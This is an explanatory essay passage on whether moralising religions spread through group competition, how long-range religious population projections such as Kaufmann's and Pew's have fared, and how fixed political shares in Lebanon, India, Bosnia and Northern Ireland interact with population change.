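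A Seshat researcher replied, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that the critics had mishandled gods who arrived from abroad. If an empire of ten million people conquers a valley of small villages and brings its god, the valley has the god before it has a large society of its own, even though the god came from a society that was already large. Beheim and colleagues did separate the regions where conquest or missionaries had brought the first recorded moralising god. Social complexity rose steadily in the six that remained, but six regions are too few to settle a question about all of world history.

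Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021 after their own reanalysis weakened its conclusions, according to Retraction Watch (2021). They then corrected and expanded the data. Whitehouse, François and colleagues say in *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* that the main findings did not change significantly. A companion analysis by Turchin and colleagues (2022) found that war, supported by the resources to wage it, promoted both large societies and moralising religion, which would explain why the two went together.

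Both sides had a stake in the result. Norenzayan, Henrich, Slingerland and Lang helped write the critique, while several Seshat researchers had long argued that war made societies large. The retracted paper clearly mishandled missing data, but that doesn't establish that the gods came first, because methods for filling gaps also depend on assumptions about societies that left no record.

Because written records were lacking, Joseph Watts and colleagues (2015) used ethnographers' descriptions of 96 Austronesian societies, whose peoples live between Madagascar and Easter Island. They used a family tree of the languages to reconstruct the order in which beliefs and political systems had changed. Belief in supernatural punishment tended to come before complex political systems, but belief in a moralising high god, such as an all-seeing creator who cares about honesty, did not. Fear of supernatural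 punishment, for example by an offended ancestor, may therefore have helped societies to grow, even if belief in a moralising high god came later.

### Doubts about selection between groups

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this approach in his essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012). He argues that natural selection can make living things look designed because genes copy themselves with blind errors and the more successful versions multiply. Empires don't reproduce this way, and rulers often plan their institutions, so calling an empire's victory "selection" adds little to an ordinary historical account. He also argues that a group can win wars without selfless members, since a king can conscript peasants and hang deserters.

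Henrich, in *Too late*, replied that models of cultural evolution and group selection had already proved useful. The comparisons of F_ST support him, because the models gave researchers a reason to measure something historians had not. The Price equation also applies whether people invented a custom by accident or on purpose. Pinker's point about coercion is harder to answer, because Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, themselves count coercion as part of what holds large societies together, along with chains of command, shared symbols and institutions that people consider legitimate. A religion may have spread with an army whose soldiers fought mainly because they had no choice.

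Nicolas Baumard and Pascal Boyer, who study the psychology of religion, accept that moralising religions spread widely but doubt that they spread by helping the groups that adopted them. In a 2013 article they pointed out that large societies such as ancient Rome had flourished with gods who cared more about offerings than about good conduct. They think moralising religions appeal to a sense of fairness that people already have, by promising that good deeds will be rewarded and bad ones punished. Later, with several colleagues, they found that the first appearance of these religions was more closely linked to affluence than to political complexity.

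Defenders of Norenzayan's theory answer that this is too strict a standard for a moralising god. Greeks and Romans called on gods to witness their oaths and expected them to punish anyone who broke one, which may be enough to support a market. The two explanations are also compatible. A promise of cosmic justice might attract individual converts and make them more trustworthy partners, and the existing data can't show how much each effect contributed.

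### What winning selects for

As with growth through births, a religion's spread through its society's success is not evidence that the religion is true. A trader who believes that a god is watching uses honest weights whether or not the god exists, and a trader in the next kingdom may be just as honest because he fears a different god.

A group's religion may not have contributed to the group's success. Most Mexicans' ancestors became Catholic after Spain conquered the Aztec empire with steel weapons, local allies and the help of smallpox. If the epidemics had killed the Spaniards instead, far fewer Mexicans would be Catholic today, but the arguments for Catholicism would be no weaker. In the Price equation, the conquest would increase the covariance between success and every Spanish custom, including the Mass and guitar playing, whether or not the custom helped Spain win.

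Competition between groups is more closely connected with morality than with religious truth, because it can favor honesty and helping people in need, though only as far as these benefit the group. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who raid other peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men. The raiders admired men who attacked other peoples and condemned men who attacked fellow Turkana. Fighting with other peoples caused about half of all deaths among Turkana men, while fighting among themselves caused 1 percent.

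Religious practices can also strengthen a society's rulers at the expense of everyone else. In a study of 93 Austronesian cultures, Watts and colleagues (2016) found that human sacrifice helped keep class divisions in place once they existed. The victims were often slaves or other people of low status.

Imitation comes closest to choosing a way of life on its merits, because people can see whether their neighbours are healthier or safer. They seldom know which custom is responsible, though. The men of Ilahita could see that the Abelam were winning, but not whether the Tambaran cult was the reason, so they copied its rituals along with the arrangements between clans that may have caused the Abelam's victories.

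## Long-range religious projections and how they have fared

Demographers can project a religion's future share of a population from current rates of birth, death, migration and religious switching, and some of their projections are now old enough to check. A projection shows what would happen if certain rates held but, unlike a forecast, doesn't claim that they will. Its arithmetic can therefore be correct even if the projected share turns out to be far from the actual one.

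### One age group over five years

The projection for the Parsis carried each age group forward using only births and deaths. Each step is more complicated when people also migrate and change religion. Suppose a country has 150,000 women aged 20 to 24, of whom 100,000 are religious and 50,000 are unaffiliated. Over five years, 0.3 percent of the women die. Among the survivors, 8 percent of the religious women leave religion and 3 percent of the unaffiliated women take it up. Meanwhile, 1,500 religious women and 500 unaffiliated women arrive from abroad. Each year, there are 100 births per 1,000 religious women and 60 per 1,000 unaffiliated women.

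| | Religious | Unaffiliated |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 20–24 at the start | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| After deaths | 99,700 | 49,850 |
| After switching | 93,220 | 56,330 |
| After migration | 94,720 | 56,830 |
| Babies born over the five years | 48,680 | 16,020 |

Women who were 20 to 24 are now 25 to 29, and the next step starts from their new number and uses the rates for that age. The demographer does the same for men and every other age group. The number of babies depends on the average number of women in each group during the period, and the surviving babies of mothers of all ages become the new group aged 0 to 4. In *The future size of religiously affiliated and unaffiliated populations*, Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2015) assumed that children have their mother's religion until they become young adults, when some switch at the rates seen in recent generations.

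Ten of these steps cover 50 years. Using two 25-year generations instead gives a rougher answer that is easier to check by hand. Suppose 65 percent of adults are religious, and religious women have an average of 2.1 children while other women have 1.6. Suppose also that 30 percent of children raised with a religion leave it, and 20 percent of other children join one.

| Change to the assumptions | Religious share after 50 years |
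|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Fertility gap half as large again | 53% |
| No fertility gap | 46% |
| Leaving half as common again | 38% |
| Nobody switches | 76% |

An error in the rate of leaving matters much more here than an equally large error in the fertility gap. The fertility error would matter more for a group like the Amish, who have very large families and see few of their children leave the group.

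### Kaufmann's forecast

Eric Kaufmann predicted in a 2009 talk that populations would become more religious and conservative in the long run because religious people had more children. He expected this to reverse decades or even centuries of secularization without mass conversions. The Belfer Center summarized the talk in *Demographic Projections Predict Fundamentalist Populations Surpassing Secular Counterparts*.

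The book that followed in 2010 focused mainly on fundamentalists. Collins, in *Kaufmann's Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, explains that Kaufmann saw the family sizes of ordinary Catholics, Protestants and Muslims in the West converging, while the strictest members of each faith still had far more children. In Britain, Orthodox Jews were 17 percent of Jews but had three quarters of Jewish births. Kaufmann compared the process to insects developing resistance to the pesticide DDT, because secular society draws away the less committed believers and leaves those who resist its influence.

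He also predicted that most large European countries would be 10 to 15 percent Muslim by 2050, and Sweden 20 to 25 percent. He expected American opposition to homosexuality to decline only slightly by mid-century, and opposition to abortion to rise from 60 to 75 percent by 2100. He predicted that the Haredim would form a majority, presumably of Israel's Jews, soon after 2050.

Skirbekk, Goujon and Kaufmann (2008), in *Secularism, fundamentalism or Catholicism*, projected the religious makeup of the United States from 2003 to 2043. They divided Americans into 11 groups by religion and ethnicity and allowed for births, migration, upbringing and conversion. In their projection, Hispanic Catholics grow from 10 to 18 percent of the population, while Protestants shrink from 47 to 39 percent. They expected the nonreligious share to peak before 2043, because secular Americans had few children and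 most immigrants were religious.

### Gains within religions, losses within countries

Kaufmann was largely right that strict groups would gain on moderate ones within religions. In the United States, mainline Protestants have declined faster than evangelicals, so evangelicals rose from 59 to 68 percent of the two groups combined between 2007 and 2023–24. Among American Jews, younger generations are more likely to be Orthodox and more likely to belong to no branch of Judaism, while the moderate branches have shrunk. Much of this shift comes from moderates leaving religion, so a strict group can come to dominate its faith without growing as a share of the country's population.

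This is less evident among Muslims in the Middle East and North Africa. Adults under 40 there are 12 percentage points less likely than older adults to pray daily, although some may become more devout as they age.

Within countries, the forecast has mostly failed. Hackett and colleagues estimate that the Christian share of the US population fell from 78.3 to 64.0 percent between 2010 and 2020. Worldwide, the Christian share fell by at least five percentage points in 40 countries and rose by that much only in Mozambique. The unaffiliated share rose by at least five points in 35 countries and fell by that much in none.

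Israel is the main exception because its Haredi population is growing quickly, but Haredim are unlikely to become a majority of Israeli Jews soon after 2050. Israel now has one Haredi for every four or five other Jews. If that ratio rises 2.3-fold each generation, as recent birth rates suggest, Haredim will be about a third of Israeli Jews in the 2050s and pass half around 2080. Official projections have been closer to this pace. In 2017 Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics projected that Haredim would be 40 percent of Israeli Jews, and 32 percent of all Israelis, in 2065.

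Other strict groups in Europe have grown more slowly than the Haredim. Kaufmann named the Dutch towns of Urk and Staphorst as strongholds of orthodox Calvinism, where families are large. The number of births in each town has been flat for about 30 years, while births in the Netherlands as a whole fell by about 15 percent.

American opposition to homosexuality has fallen much faster than Kaufmann projected. Gallup found that 44 percent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 2010 and 68 percent in 2025. Births can't have caused such a large change in 15 years, so many adults must have changed their minds.

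France provides a longer test. In the late eighteenth century, the more secular parts of the country were the first to turn to smaller families. Two centuries later, Christians are 46 percent of the population. Births could still outnumber departures if fewer people left religion, but the French case shows that a fertility advantage can last for many generations without making a country more religious.

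### The unaffiliated were supposed to lose ground

Kaufmann's case is strongest for the world as a whole, because populations grow much faster in religious countries than in secular ones. Most people in sub-Saharan Africa, which his book gave little attention, are Christian or Muslim. The region's share of the world's population rose by 2 percentage points between 2010 and 2020, to 14.3 percent.

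In 2015 Hackett and colleagues projected that the unaffiliated share of the world's population would fall from 16.4 percent in 2010 to 13.2 percent in 2050, because the unaffiliated were older and had fewer children. They expected switching to add a net 61 million people to the unaffiliated over those four decades, too few to offset the demographic disadvantage. They criticized the model by Abrams, Yaple and Wiener, which forecast that religion would disappear in several countries, for ignoring demography.

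Instead, the unaffiliated share rose during the first decade, from 23.3 to 24.2 percent, according to figures published in 2025. The starting figure is much higher than the old 16.4 percent because the researchers changed how they measured religion in China. *Why we revised our estimates for 2010* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) explains that they had previously combined questions about identity, belief and practice, and so counted 52 percent of Chinese people as unaffiliated. They now use only answers to a question about *zongjiao*, a word that implies a formal commitment to organized religion. By this measure, 87 percent of Chinese people were unaffiliated in 2010. A woman who burns incense to the Buddha but doesn't think of herself as belonging to a religion could be counted as Buddhist in the old figures and unaffiliated in the new ones.

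It would therefore be wrong to compare the 24.2 percent in 2020 with the 13.2 percent projected for 2050. A better comparison uses regions where the revision changed the 2010 figures very little. The table compares the 2015 projection with estimates from *Religiously unaffiliated population change* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025). The European figure for 2020 is a rough calculation from that paper's estimate that Europe has a tenth of the world's unaffiliated people.

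| Unaffiliated people | 2010 | Projected for 2050 | Estimated for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 59 million | 111 million | 114 million |
| Europe | 140 million | 162 million | about 190 million |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 45 million | 65 million | 77 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 26 million | 50 million | 29 million |

In three of the four regions, the number of unaffiliated people passed its projected 2050 level three decades early. In North America and Latin America together, their number rose by about 85 million in ten years, more than the net gain from switching that was projected for the whole world over forty years. Some of the 85 million were children born to unaffiliated parents, but unaffiliated people have relatively few children. In Africa, their number grew more slowly than projected.

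Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions* projected that the religiously unaffiliated would reach 26 percent of North America's population by 2050 with religious switching and stay at 17 percent without it. Their share had already reached 30 percent by 2020. The model allowed switching only in young adulthood, so it would have missed anyone who gave up religion in middle age.

Hackett and colleagues tested how errors in their switching rates would affect the projection. Raising the rates by 50 percent in favour of the unaffiliated brought their share of the world's population in 2050 to only 14.3 percent, and raising them in favour of religion brought it to 12.2 percent. These results made the projected fall look secure, but the switching data covered only 70 countries, with 43 percent of the world's people. Everywhere else the rate was assumed to be zero, so raising it by 50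 percent changed nothing. Those countries included China, which had more than 60 percent of the world's unaffiliated people on the old measure.

They had thought religion was probably growing in China, so leaving out Chinese switching would, if anything, make the projected unaffiliated share too high. On the new measure, the unaffiliated rose from 87 to 90 percent of China's population between 2010 and 2020. Those three points represent about 40 million people, or half a percentage point of the world's population. The rise in the United States added about another half point. Without these two changes, the global unaffiliated share would have stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Births and age structure did work against the unaffiliated, as projected, but switching raised their share more than the projection had allowed for.

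The unaffiliated are older than religious people worldwide because so many live in China and Japan, where the population is older on average. But within the United States, most of Europe and even China, the unaffiliated are younger than the religious. In North America in 2010, the median age was 30 for unaffiliated women and 40 for religious women. A younger group has a larger share of women of childbearing age, which partly offsets having fewer children per woman.

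The estimates for 2020 are an imperfect test because some rest on old censuses. India's next census was delayed, so Hackett and colleagues carried its 2011 figures forward using differences in births and age. Egypt's figures start from a 2006 census. Any switching in those countries since those censuses would be missing from the estimates too.

The model that Hackett and colleagues criticized has so far done well in the Netherlands. It forecast that nearly 70 percent of the Dutch would be unaffiliated by mid-century. The share was 54 percent in 2020 and, at the model's fitted rate, would reach about 71 percent in 2050. But this is only one country, and its religious families are too small to expose the model's main weakness, which is that it leaves out births.

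### Growth rates that didn't last

The simplest long-range projections assume a constant growth rate for a century. In 1984 Rodney Stark projected that the Latter-day Saints would have nearly 64 million members in 2080 if they grew by 30 percent a decade, and 265 million if they grew by 50 percent. Kaufmann quoted the lower figure as a conservative estimate.

The church reported 16.7 million members in 2020, compared with about 13.3 million on Stark's lower path. That lead came from earlier decades, as membership growth slowed from 67 percent in the 1980s to 43 percent in the 1990s, 28 percent in the 2000s and 18 percent in the 2010s. If membership kept growing by 18 percent a decade, the church would have about 45 million members in 2080, but the rate has fallen in every decade since Stark wrote. The number of children added to the rolls each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019,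 before the pandemic reduced it further. Utah, where most people are Latter-day Saints, now has fertility below replacement.

A similar mistake led some Israelis to fear that Muslims would become a majority. In the early 1960s Muslim women in Israel had about nine children each, and Jewish women had about 3.4. If those rates continued, a minority of 15 percent would become a majority in two generations. But Muslim fertility fell steeply, and Jewish fertility rose from its low point in the 1990s. By 2025 Jewish women had more children on average than Muslim women.

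The United Nations has also tended to expect too many births. Its projections of European fertility for the early 1990s were all too high. The 2015 religious projection used the United Nations' national birth rates, so it could overestimate growth in today's most religious regions if fertility there falls faster than expected. Women in sub-Saharan Africa had 6.8 children on average in 1980 and about 4.6 by around 2020. How quickly that number keeps falling will strongly affect whether the world becomes more religious.

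### Births soon after migration

Projections for immigrant groups can go wrong even if birth rates don't change, because women often have children soon after they arrive. A couple may put off having a baby until they have settled, or live apart until the wife can join her husband. This inflates the total fertility rate, which is the sum of the current birth rates at every age. If a fifth of newly arrived women at each age from 20 to 39 have a baby in their first year, their total fertility rate is 4 (0.2 × 20 years), even if each woman has only two children in her lifetime.

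In the 1990s and 2000s, the total fertility rate of Hispanic women in the United States overstated how many children they would have. The rate ranged from 2.6 to 3, but women who had finished having children had between 2.2 and 2.6. Researchers found a similar peak in the rate among Turkish women who moved to Germany. Hispanic fertility has since fallen below replacement, fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers now call themselves Catholic, and almost a third have no religion. The projected rise of Hispanic Catholics to 18 percent of Americans therefore looks doubtful.

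The same problem affects forecasts about Muslims in Europe, whose fertility rate rose from 2.2 to 2.6 as more migrants arrived in the 2010s. Part of that rise may be temporary, but Kaufmann's figures for 2050 are still possible. According to Pew Research Center's *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020*, Muslims made up 6 percent of Europe's population in 2020, about one point more than in 2010, and migration drove most of the increase. Whether most large European countries reach 10 to 15 percent depends more on future migration, and so on governments and wars, than on Muslim fertility.

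### The United States to 2070

Pew Research Center's later report on the United States, *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022), presents four scenarios because future rates of religious switching are uncertain. Each scenario starts in 2020, when the population was 64 percent Christian and 30 percent unaffiliated, and runs for 50 years.

| Switching after 2020 | Christian in 2070 | Unaffiliated in 2070 |
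|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 54% | 34% |
| Continues at recent rates | 46% | 41% |
| Favours the unaffiliated more, up to a limit | 39% | 48% |
| Favours the unaffiliated more, without a limit | 35% | 52% |

None of the scenarios includes a rise in switching into Christianity. Deseret News reports that the researchers considered a revival possible but thought it would take an event nobody could predict. The limit in the third scenario reflects an idea close to Kaufmann's. Stephanie Kramer, who worked on the projections, told Christianity Today that there was probably a core of committed Christians who would never leave.

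Hackett and colleagues say the decline may have levelled off since then, at least temporarily. In Pew's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24, 62 percent of adults were Christian and 29 percent were unaffiliated. The Christian share had fallen from 78 percent in 2007, but had stayed between 60 and 64 percent in Pew's surveys since 2019. In the same study, 80 percent of the oldest adults were Christian, compared with 46 percent of those aged 18 to 24. As the older people die, the Christian share will start falling again unless the young become more religious with age or the next generation is more religious than they are.

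Skirbekk, Goujon and Kaufmann projected that the unaffiliated share would peak before 2043. It rose from 16 percent of adults in 2007 to 29 percent, and if it has now peaked, they were right. Protestants declined much faster than projected, to 40 percent of adults in 2023–24, which is close to the 39 percent projected for the whole population two decades later.

Even a lasting pause in religious switching would not produce the religious growth Kaufmann predicted. In the scenario where nobody switches after 2020, the Christian share falls by ten points because Christians are older than other Americans and many immigrants belong to other religions. For births to reverse that fall, American Christians would need a much larger advantage in family size than they have now, and their children would have to stay Christian.

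## Political shares fixed against population change

A community that expects to shrink can protect its influence by securing a fixed share of political power while it is still large. It might ask for a guaranteed number of seats in parliament or an office that only its members can hold. A growing community gains more if shares of power are updated to match a new census.

Suppose a hill region and a coastal region divide a parliament of 100 seats in proportion to population. The hills have 550,000 people and 55 seats, and the coast has 450,000 people and 45 seats. Over a generation, the coastal population grows by half, to 675,000, while the hill population stays the same. Reallocating the seats by population would give the coast 55 seats and the hills 45. If the law fixes the old shares, the coast keeps 45 seats, and each represents 15,000 people instead of 10,000.

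Fixed shares therefore weaken the political reward for having more children. Extra births on the coast win it no seats and dilute each coastal voter's influence. Some reward remains because the coast may expect to renegotiate the shares one day, when a larger population will strengthen its case.

### Lebanon

Lebanon held its last census in 1932, under French rule. Officials reported that Christians were slightly more than half of the population, but this majority depended partly on whom they counted. Rania Maktabi explains in *The Lebanese Census of 1932 Revisited* (1999) that officials counted many emigrants, most of them Christian, and denied nationality to some largely Muslim groups living in the country.

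When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five for Muslims and Druze, or 55 percent of the total. The National Pact, an unwritten agreement of the same year, reserved the presidency for a Maronite Catholic and the office of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim. By a custom that developed soon afterwards, the speaker of parliament is a Shia Muslim.

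Muslims had larger families, and for decades Christians were more likely to emigrate, so the ratio increasingly overstated the Christian share of the population. Muslim politicians asked for a new census, while Christian politicians wanted any new count to include emigrants. Resentment of the ratio was one cause of the civil war that began in 1975, along with the presence of armed Palestinian groups and the poverty of many Shia areas. In 1989 Lebanese politicians meeting in Taif, Saudi Arabia, agreed to divide parliament equally between Christians and Muslims and to move much of the president's power to the cabinet.

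They also agreed to phase out the division of power by religion, but this has not happened. Christians now make up roughly a third of Lebanese citizens, according to estimates that rely heavily on voter rolls. If that is right, a Christian has about twice as much representation in parliament as a Muslim. Within the Muslim half, Sunnis and Shia have 27 seats each, so neither community can gain a seat by having more children.

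The Lebanese still argue about numbers, but now mainly about who can become a citizen. A Lebanese woman who marries a foreigner can't pass her nationality to their children. Opponents often say changing this law would add too many Muslims, because many of the fathers are Palestinian or Syrian. A group's power can also change while its share of seats stays fixed. The Shia movement Hezbollah became the strongest force in Lebanon through its weapons, social services and Iranian support, without any increase in the number of Shia seats.

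### India's frozen seats

India fixed the parliamentary shares of its states rather than its religions, partly to encourage smaller families. The constitution allots seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to each state's population. A state that persuaded couples to have fewer children would therefore lose seats to one that did not. In 1976 parliament froze each state's number of seats at the level based on the 1971 census.

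This freeze was due to end with the first census after 2000, but parliament extended it to the first census after 2026. The statement of reasons attached to Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Eighty-fourth Amendment) Act, 2002* (2002) called the extension a "motivational measure" to help state governments stabilize their populations. Whether the freeze motivated anyone is hard to tell. It removed a penalty for cutting births but offered no reward, and fertility fell in the northern states as well as in the southern states that the freeze protected.

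Fertility fell earlier in India's south than in its north, so the north's population grew faster. According to Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?*, the Hindi-speaking states of the north had 1.64 times as many people as the south in 1971 and 2.17 times as many in 2011. The government projects a ratio of 2.63 by 2036. In 1976 members of parliament represented nearly equal numbers of people in every state. Jha (2026) calculates in *New delimitation strengthens one balance while weakening other* that by 2011 a member from Rajasthan represented 2.76 million people and one from Kerala 1.67 million.

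In April 2026 the national government, led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), tried to end the freeze. It proposed enlarging the Lok Sabha and allocating the seats by the 2011 census. Ministers promised every state 50 percent more seats, but the bill did not include that promise. PRS Legislative Research calculated in *The Delimitation Bill, 2026* (2026) that Tamil Nadu's share of the seats would fall from about 7.2 to 5.9 percent. The bill failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed.

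In November the government proposed the opposite rule, under which each state would receive 50 percent more seats and keep its existing share until 2051. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that the lower house passed the package by 363 votes to 166, and the upper house by 177 to 65 on 3 December. One of Tamil Nadu's main parties supported it after obtaining a written guarantee of the state's 7.18 percent share. At least half of the state legislatures must still approve the constitutional amendment, but The Straits Times' *More MPs, new electoral map* (2026) describes this as a formality because the government's alliance controls enough of them.

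The table compares two states that would gain from a new allocation with two that would lose. The last column comes from estimates by Milan Vaishnav and Andy Robaina in *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (Hindustan Times). The other figures come from PRS Legislative Research.

| State | Seats now | Seats by 2011 population, same size of house | People per member in 2029 under the December package |
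|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | 2.1 million |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 2.3 million |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 1.3 million |
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 1.2 million |

Vaishnav and Robaina estimate that a vote in Kerala will count about 1.9 times as much as one in Bihar in 2029, and about 2.4 times as much by 2051. A young voter in Bihar will have less influence because of the family sizes her grandparents' generation chose. Northern politicians have still complained little. Most of their states have BJP governments, and a larger house gives these states more seats even if their share stays the same.

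India is holding a census with a reference date of 1 March 2027, its first since 2011. Under the December package, the census can't change any state's share of seats before 2051. It may not affect the new constituency boundaries within each state either, because officials must draw these from the latest census figures published when the law takes effect. According to Outlook India's *More Seats, New Constituencies* (2026), the latest published figures at the end of November were still those from 2011.

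### People outside the named groups

A rule that divides power between groups must specify which groups count. The peace agreement that ended Bosnia's war in 1995 named three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. Each has one of the three seats in the presidency and five of the 15 seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament. In the 2013 census, Bosniaks were 50 percent of the population, Serbs 31 percent and Croats 15 percent. About 130,000 people, or nearly 4 percent, gave another identity or none.

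Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for Bosnia and Herzegovina's presidency or its House of Peoples. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* that this was discrimination. The rules also exclude Serbs living in the Federation and Bosniaks living in Republika Srpska from the presidency, because only Republika Srpska elects the Serb member and only the Federation elects the Bosniak and Croat members. In 2019 Human Rights Watch estimated that about 400,000 people could not run because of their ethnicity, religion or place of residence.

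Slaven Kovačević lives in Sarajevo and had not declared himself a member of any of the three peoples. Earlier cases had concerned the right to stand for office, but he mainly argued that the rules stopped him from voting for the candidates he preferred (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). A chamber of the court agreed in 2023 by six votes to one (N1, *European Court overturns initial ruling in Kovacevic v. Bosnia case*, 2025).

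The Grand Chamber, a larger panel of the same court, declared his case inadmissible in June 2025. It found, by 16 votes to 1 according to Verfassungsblog (2025), that he had abused the right to apply to the court. It also found that he had not shown that the rules harmed him directly. The court registry's summary of *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) describes his complaint as an abstract critique of the law. The Grand Chamber therefore did not rule on whether the system was fair to voters like him. The 2009 judgment still stands, but sixteen years after it Bosnia had not changed its constitution to comply.

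Even the named groups can lose control of their fixed seats. Any voter in the Federation can vote in either the Bosniak or the Croat contest for the presidency, and Bosniaks outnumber Croats there by about three to one. Željko Komšić won the Croat seat four times between 2006 and 2022, largely with Bosniak votes, and many Croats say he doesn't represent them.

Northern Ireland shares power without reserving seats for Catholics or Protestants. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, voters elect the 90 members of the Assembly by proportional representation, and each member then registers as a unionist, a nationalist or neither. Unionists want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want to join the Republic of Ireland. The largest party chooses the first minister, and the largest party from the other side usually chooses the deputy, who has equal powers. Some decisions, including the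 budget, need substantial support from both sides.

This system has survived a change in the population that left Catholics outnumbering Protestants. The share of people from a Protestant background fell from 53 percent in 2001 to 43.5 percent in 2021, while the share from a Catholic background rose only from 44 to 45.7 percent. The Protestant share shrank because more people had no religious background and the Protestant population was older. In 2022 the nationalist party Sinn Féin became the largest party for the first time, and in 2024 its leader in the Assembly became first minister without any need to rewrite the constitution.

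However, votes did not simply follow religious background. Nationalist parties fell from 39 seats in 2017 to 35 in 2022, although the number of Catholics had grown. Unionists also lost seats. Members who belonged to neither side rose from 11 to 18, most of them from the Alliance Party. If each group's share of seats had been fixed, their voters could not have increased their representation.

Those 18 members still have less power than the others. A contested decision can pass with 60 percent of the votes if at least 40 percent of unionists and 40 percent of nationalists support it. If all 35 nationalists, all 18 unaligned members and 14 of the 37 unionists voted for a budget, it would have the support of 74 percent of the Assembly but would fail because only 38 percent of unionists backed it. The unaligned members have no such veto. The large parties can also stop the government by refusing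 to take part, as they did from 2017 to 2020 and from 2022 to 2024.

Population also still matters in Northern Ireland, despite power-sharing. The agreement provides for a referendum on joining the Republic if a majority seems likely to vote for it, so unionists have reason to watch the census. But recent surveys have put support for a united Ireland at around a third, well below the Catholic share of the population.

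### Do groups have children to win power?

Politicians often talk as if births were a form of political competition. Mohan reports in *Andhra Pradesh mulls ₹25,000 birth incentive to arrest falling TFR* that M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, joked at a mass wedding in October 2024 that the threat to the state's seats might lead couples to aim for 16 children. Neighbouring Andhra Pradesh went further and in 2024 repealed a law that barred people with more than two children from standing in local elections. In May 2026 its chief minister announced payments of 30,000 rupees for a third child and 40,000 for a fourth.

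Seats may not be the main reason for these payments. The state's fertility rate is 1.5, and Hindustan Times' *What's behind Andhra's ‘have 3-4 kids’ cash incentive?* (2026) notes that the chief minister's public argument was about the ageing population. The News Minute's *After delimitation row Andhra CM announces cash incentives for larger families* (2026) reports that his was also the only southern government that had not opposed the April plan, although the state's share of the enlarged house would probably have fallen. PRS Legislative Research calculated that the combined share of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana would drop from 7.7 to 6.9 percent. If Andhra Pradesh keeps paying for births under the new freeze, when they can't win it a seat before 2051, it probably has reasons other than seats.

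Individual couples have even less reason to have children for political ends. In 2011, India had about 2.2 million people for each seat in the Lok Sabha. An extra child would add less than a two-millionth of a seat to a state's fair share, while the parents would bear most of the cost of raising her. A community that wanted to win seats through births would face the same free-rider problem as a church that relies on volunteers. Leaders can give couples more reason to have children by paying parents or making large families respectable, but an appeal to outnumber the other side gives them little.

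Fertility trends suggest that few couples have more children to increase their group's political share. India's National Family Health Survey found that Hindu women had 3.3 children on average in 1992–93 and 1.9 in 2019–21, while the Muslim average fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Hindu nationalists were urging Hindus to have more children during those years. In Quebec, French Canadians once spoke of a "revenge of the cradle" against the English-speaking majority. But Quebec's fertility fell from about four children per woman in the late 1950s to below replacement in the 1970s, just as its independence movement was growing strong.

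In Quebec, payments to parents raised births more than national rivalry did. From 1988 the province paid parents up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a child. In *Subsidizing the Stork* (2005), Kevin Milligan compared families there with similar families elsewhere in Canada, and estimated that births rose by 12 percent on average among eligible families and by 25 percent among those who could receive the full amount. But Quebec's birth rate stayed below replacement.

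Large Catholic families in Northern Ireland are also weak evidence of political competition. Women in the Republic averaged about four children in the 1960s, though over 90 percent of people there were Catholic and they had no rival group to outnumber. Catholic teaching and late access to contraception could explain large families on both sides of the border. But Lincoln Day (1968) found some evidence for a political effect. Among developed countries, Catholics had notably larger families than non-Catholics mainly where Catholics were a sizeable minority.

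Some later research also supports the idea. Thorsten Janus (2013), in *The political economy of fertility*, found higher birth rates in countries that combined ethnic diversity with weak institutions, where a larger group might expect to seize more. Such countries also tend to have poor schools and little provision for old age, both of which can raise fertility. National averages also can't show which groups had the extra children. The demographer Philippe Fargues (2000) argued that conflict with Israel helped keep Palestinian fertility high even as education spread. He also pointed to aid and public services that made children cheaper to raise, so the political motive is hard to isolate even there.

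Fixed shares weaken the political reward for having children, but that reward seems to have had little effect on most couples. Fertility in Lebanon fell from about five children per woman in 1970 to about two in the early 2000s. It fell just as low in Tunisia, which is almost entirely Sunni and has no sectarian seats, so Lebanon's decline doesn't show that fixed shares discourage births.

### Contested counts and conflict

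Population change can contribute to violence even when it doesn't affect how many children people have. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft has applied a theory about rising and declining states to groups within a country. A growing group may fight because its political share lags behind its numbers, while a shrinking one may fight before it loses its advantage. On this account, the danger comes partly from what each side expects, so a projection or a disputed census could raise tension before either side has lost a seat.

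Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, compared ethnic groups around the world between 1946 and 2005 and found that those without a place in national government were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. This suggests a risk both in keeping shares fixed, which can shut out a growing group, and in recounting the population, which can take power from a shrinking one. The study measured access to government, not population change, so it doesn't show which risk is greater.

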